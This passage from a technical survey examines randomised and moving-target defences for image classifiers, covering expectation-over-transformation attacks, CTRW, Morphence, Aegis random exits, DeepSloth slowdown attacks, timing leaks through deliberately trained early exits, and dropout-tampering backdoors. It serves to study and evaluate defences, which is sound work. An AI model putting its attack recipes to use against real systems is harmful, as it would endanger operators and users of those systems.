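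(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(x + Δ; rᵢ), y)

where x is the image, y its correct label, L the error and r₁ to rₙ are n random draws. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's draws, only how the defence generates them. This method is called expectation over transformation.

Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), the defence by Ma and colleagues that multiplies one layer's inputs by random weights, shows how much averaging can recover. With an average weight μ of 1 and a spread σ of 3, the gradients from two draws have a cosine of only 0.1. But all draws share the same average direction. In the simplified case where many random weights have the same μ and σ, the cosine between that direction and the mean of n gradients is about

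μ / √(μ² + σ²/n)

This is 0.32 for one draw and 0.96 for 100. With 100 draws, a step of the same length therefore raises the average error about three times as much, but it requires 100 times as many gradient calculations.

Averaging only helps if a suitable image exists. If no small change fools the network under most draws, the randomness gives real protection.

### How the early defences failed

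In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed transforming each image at random before classifying it, and wrote that this "makes the network much more robust to adversarial images". Lucas and colleagues recount that attackers overcame the defence by applying the same random transformations while designing their images. Also in 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several other defences that had made the gradients hard to use without making the networks much harder to fool.

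The failures led to the rule that testers should attack a random defence first with its randomness fixed and then with it restored. With one random draw fixed, the network behaves like an ordinary one, so a standard attack should work. If it doesn't, either the attack is faulty or something other than randomness protects the network. In the second step, the tester averages over more and more draws until the attack stops improving. The difference between the two results shows how much the randomness contributes to the defence.

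A fair test still lets the defender keep the random draws secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", since such attacks were tuned on earlier defences.

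### CTRW's results

Ma and colleagues compared CTRW with the same networks without random weights. They trained both versions on manipulated images. Most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18.

| Attack | No random weights | CTRW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 83.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 56.7% | 66.5% |
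| The same with momentum, five steps | 55.0% | 65.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 47.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 82.5% |

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with CTRW was 60.2% accurate under 50 steps of PGD with a limit of 4, compared with 39.2% for a network with standard adversarial training.

Without random weights, 20 steps of PGD do more damage than a single step, and AutoAttack does more than either. With CTRW, the order is reversed, both in this network and in the other three CIFAR networks that Ma and colleagues tested. The reversal is suspicious because a 20-step attack has far more freedom than a single-step one, so it should do at least as much damage if it is working properly. The randomness may therefore be disrupting the attacks more than it reduces the number of images that could fool the network.

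The DeepFool result is even less reassuring. This attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer, so its images only just fool the network. In a version of CTRW without the lower bound on the spread, training had made the random weights almost fixed, yet accuracy under DeepFool was still 78.4%. Very little randomness is enough to make such an image fail, and an attacker could probably compensate by making the change slightly larger.

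Ma and colleagues draw one set of random weights, use it for every step of the attack, and then test the finished image on a new draw. Their main tests do not include an attack that averages over many draws. Accuracy stayed at about 69% when they increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, but the extra steps mostly fit the image more closely to weights that the defender will not use again. CTRW's accuracy against an adaptive attacker could therefore be considerably lower than the table shows.

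### Renewing a pool of models

Another defence keeps several models and replaces them before an attacker can study them. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) designed such a defence for systems like those that recognise road signs in cars. They assume that the attacker can steal the factory-installed model and the training data.

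The car's computer makes 20 copies of the factory model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and retrains each copy until its accuracy stops improving. This took about 45 minutes for road signs, and an electric car could do it while charging overnight. The 20 models vote on each image, and if they disagree, the system can ask the driver to decide.

Images designed to fool the factory model fooled a single new model 7% to 17% of the time. With 20 models, the vote was right for up to 98% of such images on CIFAR-10 and road signs. However, the strictest setting, which raises an alarm at any disagreement, also flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

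These attacks were mild, changing each image as little as possible. Images with larger changes fooled a new model more often. Song and colleagues also excluded attacks designed against the pool itself from their threat model.

*DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), an extended version of the work, considers stronger attackers. One makes a private pool from the stolen factory model and designs images that fool it, which is close to averaging over draws. Another uses the stolen training data to design a single pattern that fools the network on many images. The paper reports that the defence remained effective against both. But an attacker who obtained a pool that never changed could defeat the defence 50% to 57% of the time, so it depends heavily on keeping the current models secret.

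*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) therefore renews the models for every video frame. A separate network turns random numbers into the weights of a complete road-sign classifier in 0.1 milliseconds, which leaves an attacker almost no time to steal the models in use. An attacker who did have them could evade detection 52% of the time when the system raised false alarms on 1.1% of inputs, and 37% of the time when it raised them on 5.2%. However, the network that generates the models stays the same, so an attacker who stole it could generate any number of sample models and design an image that fools most of them.

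### Morphence

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, replace the pool after a set number of queries. Each pool has ten models, which the defender makes in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the weights of a base model.
2. Retrain each copy on differently altered images, such as rotated or shifted ones, so that the copies differ more.
3. Train some of the copies on manipulated images as well. In the tests, this was five of the ten for MNIST and eight or nine for CIFAR-10.

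All ten models classify each image, and the system returns the most confident model's answer. This choice is not random, so the same image always gets the same answer until the pool changes. The tests used a new pool after every 1,000 queries.

An updated version by Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), *Morphence-2.0*, first checks whether an image looks unlike the training data. If it does, only the models trained on manipulated images can classify it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nine such models in each pool. The last column gives results for a lenient and a strict setting of the image check.

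| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Morphence | Morphence 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% / 79.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% / 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% / 52.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% / 44.7% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% / 75.1% |

The first version improved accuracy most against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Like DeepFool, this attack searches for a very small change to the image, and it often fails on other models. Against PGD, the first version was no better than guessing. It sent nearly all the PGD images to models that had not been trained on manipulated images, because those models were the most confident. The second version did better mainly because it sent these images to the right models, so the improvement came from detection rather than movement.

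Only SPSA attacked the pool. It makes small random changes to an image and uses the system's responses to estimate in which direction to change the image further. The other three attacks used the gradients of the base model, which is never used to answer queries, and did not account for the check for unusual images. An adaptive attacker would build a similar pool and try to fool both the models and the check.

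Amich and Eshete also tested renewal directly by using SPSA to design images that fooled the first pool, then sending the same images to later pools. On MNIST, 87% of the images failed to fool the later pools, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% failed. Replacing the models did little on CIFAR-10, the harder task, because the new models had mostly the same weaknesses as the old ones.

### The case against randomness

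Lucas and colleagues asked whether randomness was responsible for the success of three well-known defences:

- **Randomised smoothing** adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.
- **The energy-based defence** adds noise to an image, then adjusts the image step by step to make it more like the training data.
- **DiffPure** adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images.

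Each defence had a deterministic version that used the same noise every time. The experiment measuring the effect of repeated tries used smoothing. It classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The random version lost accuracy over repeated tries at every vote size, including the 100 copies used in the original work.

They then attacked both versions of each defence with PGD. For smoothing, the two versions were equally accurate once each vote included about five noisy copies, which suggests that the protection comes from combining several answers rather than from keeping the noise secret. Those of the energy-based defence also performed almost identically.

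DiffPure, by contrast, had an accuracy under attack of 67% with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. This loss of 21 percentage points is considerable, although Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the deterministic version kept about three-quarters of the original accuracy. However, alternating between just two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the random version. An attacker could easily learn three patterns, so the changing noise may have disrupted the attack's search more than it made the network hard to fool.

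Third, they argue that deterministic defences are easier to test. They propose trying points on a regular grid in a small part of the space around an image, in one to six dimensions. If this grid search finds images that fool the network but PGD misses them, the defence is probably just making the gradients misleading.

They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. For each network, they counted the test images that at least one of their searches could manipulate successfully, then measured the share of those images that each method could manipulate.

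| Search method | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| PGD, one run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 20 runs | 100% | 91% |

This test is much less practical on a randomised defence. One wrong answer at a grid point might be due to chance, so the tester would have to classify every point many times.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, both in use and in testing. They say designers who do include it should also test a deterministic version. They acknowledge that smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee when the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. In their experiments, however, knowing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage if the defence used at least five copies.

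### When tries are limited

Repeated tries help an attacker less when failures carry a risk. For example, a gate with face recognition might call a guard after three failures. If a manipulated photograph succeeds on 10% of draws, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting through in three tries. With a fixed network, an attacker who had a copy could test photographs at home and bring one that always works.

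Defenders can also limit how many random draws an attacker gets. A system could compute its random numbers from the image and a secret key, so that sending the same image again gives the same answer. The attacker could still get a new draw by changing a single pixel, so the system would also need to limit queries. Reusing one draw for each customer would prevent the attacker from getting new draws by changing the image, but the attacker could then gradually learn how that version behaves.

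Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness can also help against attackers who have no copy of the network and must estimate its gradients from its answers. Random answers make these estimates less accurate, so attackers need more queries. The defence is therefore most useful where the network is private and the operator limits or monitors queries.

### What carries over to bit flips

The testing rule also applies to bit-flip defences. For random exits, a tester would first fix which exits are drawn, confirm that the flips can control them, and then restore the random choice. The adaptive attacks on Aegis resemble averaging over draws because they add up the errors of all the exits. A true average would give more weight to exits that produce the output more often, and an attack that used it might make better use of its limited flips.

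Random exits are probably weaker against manipulated images than against bit flips. An altered image passes through the whole network, so an attacker can design it to fool every exit at once within the limit on changes to the image. An attacker who flips bits in the exits' final layers needs separate flips for each exit.

The difference is even greater for shuffled weights. Shuffling does nothing against manipulated images, but it usually leaves no memory position where a bit flip does damage under most orders of the weights. CoarseHammer, which targets tensors where a flip at almost any position does damage, is the closest equivalent to averaging over draws.

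An altered image affects only one answer, so the attacker must send it again for each new attempt. A flipped bit stays in memory and can affect every user's inputs, so an attacker who succeeds once may not need to hammer the memory again. But failed flips also stay in memory, where a monitor like HammerDodger's can detect them. Reloading the model removes the damage from bit flips, but an altered image that fooled the network before will work just as well on the reloaded copy.

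## Measured costs and new weaknesses

A moving target defence runs on every input, including the majority that nobody has tampered with, so small losses of accuracy or speed add up. The components it adds can also give attackers something new to exploit.

### Accuracy, size and speed with random exits

Aegis lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points in all eight networks that Wang and colleagues tested. The table gives each network's original accuracy and the change in percentage points.

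| Network and image set | No defence | Fixed exits | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.9% | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| ResNet-32, STL-10 | 74.8% | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 79.5% | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-32, Tiny ImageNet | 54.6% | −3.9 | −1.9 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 60.5% | −0.4 | −0.3 |

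Aegis never lost more accuracy than fixed exits did. One likely reason is that a network with fixed exits runs every early classifier, and any of them can end the computation with a confident but wrong prediction. Aegis skips most of them. But even a small loss of accuracy can mean noticeably more errors in an accurate network. ResNet-32 misclassified 7.2% of CIFAR-10 images without a defence and 8.5% with Aegis, which is about 17% more mistakes.

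The added classifiers enlarge a small network proportionally more than a large one. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 grew from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes and VGG-16 from 58.3 to 65.6. Wang and colleagues do not consider this an obstacle, since even small devices usually have gigabytes of memory. But internal classifiers make up more than two-thirds of the protected ResNet-32, and an attacker can flip bits in those too.

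Aegis also cut inference time to between 46.1% and 59.4% of the original on two small computers, an Nvidia Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. The speedup comes from stopping early, and drawing the exits at random reduces it. The cat photograph in the earlier example always leaves a fixed-exit network at exit 5, but with three exits drawn from nine it leaves at exit 6.2 on average. The speedup may also be smaller on a server, which often processes many inputs together and has to wait for the slowest.

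Training the internal classifiers was 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the original network. Wang and colleagues estimate that accepting an accuracy loss of about 2% could cut the classifiers' training time to less than a tenth of the original network's.

### The cost of shuffling and dummy operations

Function-preserving defences leave accuracy almost untouched but usually add a little time. Yan and colleagues compared several on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 images.

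| Defence | Change in accuracy | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShuffle | none by design | 2.5% |
| HammerDodger | none by design | 0.8% |
| RREC | +0.03 points | 5.8% |
| ObfusBFA | +0.01 points | 6.6% |

The times are only roughly comparable, because Yan and colleagues took some of them from the original papers, which used different hardware. Luo and colleagues themselves report a delay of about 3% for DeepShuffle. DeepDyve and NeuroPots, defences that check a network for damage while it runs, add delays of 9% to 10%.

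ObfusBFA's cost depends on how much it inserts. One option is a dummy layer that multiplies its input by the identity matrix I, which leaves every number as it was:

g(g(XW) · I) = g(XW)

This holds when g is ReLU, because applying ReLU again changes nothing. In a convolutional network, the dummy layer is a 1 × 1 convolution. If it follows a 3 × 3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels, it adds a ninth of that layer's computation. The other option is to add neurons whose weights and biases are all zero. Yan and colleagues found that inserting these at fewer than 30% of the possible places was enough in most cases.

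ObfusBFA inserts do-nothing instructions to protect program code. The measured running time changed by between −13.2% and +5.0%. The apparent speedups may come from better alignment of the code in memory or from chance, since each figure averages only ten runs. The extra instructions enlarged a shared library by at most 0.4% and compiled models by up to 10.7%. Rebuilding the library with a new random pattern takes about 0.8 seconds, so the owner could do it every ten minutes, as Yan and colleagues suggest.

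### Answers that change between runs

Random exits can give different answers to the same input, which makes mistakes hard to reproduce. In the cat example, one of the 84 possible draws produces the answer "dog", so an engineer would have to run the photograph 84 times on average to see the mistake again. Overall figures don't show this problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, the variance in attack success rates was below 2%, but individual images could still have received different labels.

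The owner can make answers reproducible by recording which exits the network drew for each input, then reusing those exits. With nine exits, each record takes only nine bits. Storing the seed of the random number generator would also work, but anyone who obtained it could predict future draws. If a customer disputes a decision and a second run gives a different answer, the record does not determine which answer should count.

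Shuffled networks give the same answers every time, apart from rounding differences, so ordinary tests remain repeatable. Memory and files are harder to check, because the layout in a crash report changes after each shuffle and a program library's checksum goes out of date whenever ObfusBFA rebuilds the library.

### Inputs that prevent early exits

Early exits save time only if the network becomes confident early, and an attacker can prevent that. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepSloth, an attack that makes small changes to images so that no early exit will pass its confidence threshold. Ordinary manipulated images do not prevent early exits, because they tend to make the network confidently wrong. One such attack, aimed at all the exits, made a VGG-16 network stop earlier than usual.

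DeepSloth instead pushes every internal classifier towards complete uncertainty. It looks for a change v that minimises

Σᵢ CE(Fᵢ(x + v), u)

where Fᵢ is the output of exit i, CE is the cross-entropy and u gives each of the m labels the same probability, 1/m. With ten labels, each exit's confidence moves towards 0.1. The attack could change each colour value by at most 3% of its range.

Hong and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how well a network uses its exits. A score near 1 means that most images leave very early, and 0 means that every image runs through the whole network. The table includes MSDNet, a network designed with exits from the start.

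| Network and image set | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |

The attacker can avoid the loss of accuracy that would make the attack easy to notice. A version of the attack that slightly favoured the correct label kept VGG-16 at 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still reduced its score to 0.02.

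The damage is greatest when a small device runs the first layers and sends only difficult images to a remote server. In a test with MSDNet, the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. The DeepSloth attack forced it to send 96%, which raised the delay to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, where the device already sent 67% of images, the delay rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. Altering an image took about 2 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, less than the delay it added.

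An attacker can also prepare one pattern and add it to every image, but this attack is much weaker. It lowered VGG-16's score on CIFAR-10 only from 0.77 to 0.62. Images prepared on an MSDNet, without access to the victim's network, lowered the score to 0.63.

Adversarial training helped only partly. It kept the score under attack at about 0.32, but lowered the score on ordinary images to between 0.53 and 0.61 and accuracy from 89% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs pass the early exits unusually often.

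These experiments used fixed exits. Aegis would limit the delay somewhat, because it stops at the deepest exit it has drawn even if no exit is confident. For q exits drawn from n, the average position of the deepest is

q(n + 1) / (q + 1)

or 7.5 for three exits out of nine. However, a slowdown attack could also weaken Aegis's protection against bit flips. In the earlier calculation with ten exits, a fault just before exit 6 could affect 8% of answers when every exit was confident and 92% when none was. An attacker who had damaged the later layers could therefore use uncertain images to steer more answers through the damage.

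### What the response time reveals

An image that exits the network early gets a faster answer, so anyone who can measure the response time can learn something about the image. Earlier studies inferred the predicted label this way. The attack in *Weaponizing the Exit* instead trains the network to leak a property the attacker chooses.

The attacker is a cloud company that supplies the network and runs it for customers. The company cannot read the customers' images, which stay inside a protected part of the processor, but it can time each answer. It trains the network so that inputs with a certain property leave at one exit, T. For example, a network that estimates age could send photographs of white men to exit T, although the customer never asked it to identify them.

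For inputs with the property, exit T learns from ordinary labels, which give the right answer a probability of 1. For other inputs, it learns from softened labels, which give the right answer 1 − ε and divide ε evenly among the rest. With ε = 0.6, the right answer gets 0.4, which is well below the usual threshold of 0.9 but still the highest probability of any label, so accuracy hardly suffers. The exits before T are trained the opposite way, so inputs with the property pass through them. A second training term widens the gap in confidence between the two groups.

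On a graphics card, the six exits of a VGG-16 network took between 0.41 and 1.96 milliseconds, with gaps of about 0.3 milliseconds between exits and variations of at most 0.02 milliseconds. The researchers used these timings to identify the exit correctly in more than 99% of cases.

They tested ten properties on four image sets. On average, 79% of the inputs that left at exit T had the property, and 71% of inputs with the property left there. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best method that did not manipulate the network. Accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1.3 percentage points. The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the company supplied a network without exits and the customer added them, much like the backdoors that become active when exits are added.

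One remedy is to make exits random. In the version that *Weaponizing the Exit* tests, an input that passes an exit's confidence threshold leaves with probability p and otherwise continues. An input that passes the threshold at every exit then reaches 1/p exits on average, if the network has enough of them, so p = 0.5 roughly doubles the depth it reaches. The other remedy adds a random amount of useless computation after the exit. Both remedies weakened the leak but lost part of the time that early exits save.

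Aegis uses a different rule, but it should also disrupt this attack. If it draws three exits out of nine, exit T is available only a third of the time, so at most a third of the inputs with the property could leave there. But someone who can time many similar inputs might find a pattern, because easy images would still leave earlier on average.

Shuffling avoids this leak because every input passes through the same layers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that dummy operations can change how long a layer takes and so reveal something about the network's structure. They consider this hard to exploit because the attacker has no timings from the original network to compare against.

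### Tampering with the random draw

All these defences assume that nobody can predict or control their random numbers. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, showed what an attacker can do by controlling random choices during training. Their attacker can choose only which neurons dropout switches off, and must leave the training data, the number of neurons switched off and every other calculation unchanged.

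An attack that always switched off the most active neurons stopped the network from learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 10.5%, about the level of guessing. A second attack switched off the neurons whenever a training image came from one chosen category, and the trained network never recognised that category.

The subtlest attack sets aside a tenth of the neurons in one layer and trains them only on a few images of the chosen category. Ten images were enough to bias a CIFAR-10 network. In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100, an attack on the apple category reduced the share of images labelled as apples that really were apples from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with an average of 60.9% for normal training, so checking overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. The attacked figures come from the best of five runs, on the grounds that an attacker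 can also repeat the training and pick a result.

Such tampering is hard to prove because any single choice of neurons could have occurred by chance. Yuan and colleagues point out that audits usually check a program's visible results, not its random choices, and that recording every choice in training would take too many resources.

The same trick would defeat Aegis. If an attacker has corrupted one exit out of nine, random draws of three include it only a third of the time, but a tampered generator could include it every time. An owner who records the draws could notice this, because over 900 inputs each exit should appear in about 300 draws, with a standard deviation of 14. This test would probably miss an attacker who tampered with the draw only when an image carried the trigger. An attacker who could predict the draws would not need to tamper with them, and could send the triggered image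 when the corrupted exit was due to be drawn.

Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to generate and sign the random numbers in a protected part of the processor, and to have the training program check each signature before using the number. The other is a verifiable random function, which produces each number from a secret key together with a proof that the number is genuine. An auditor, or anyone else, could later check the proofs to confirm that the recorded draws were honest, without learning the key. Either remedy should add much less overhead to random exits than to dropout. Choosing three exits out of nine takes fewer than seven random bits per input, whereas for every training example dropout needs a separate random choice for each neuron it may switch off.
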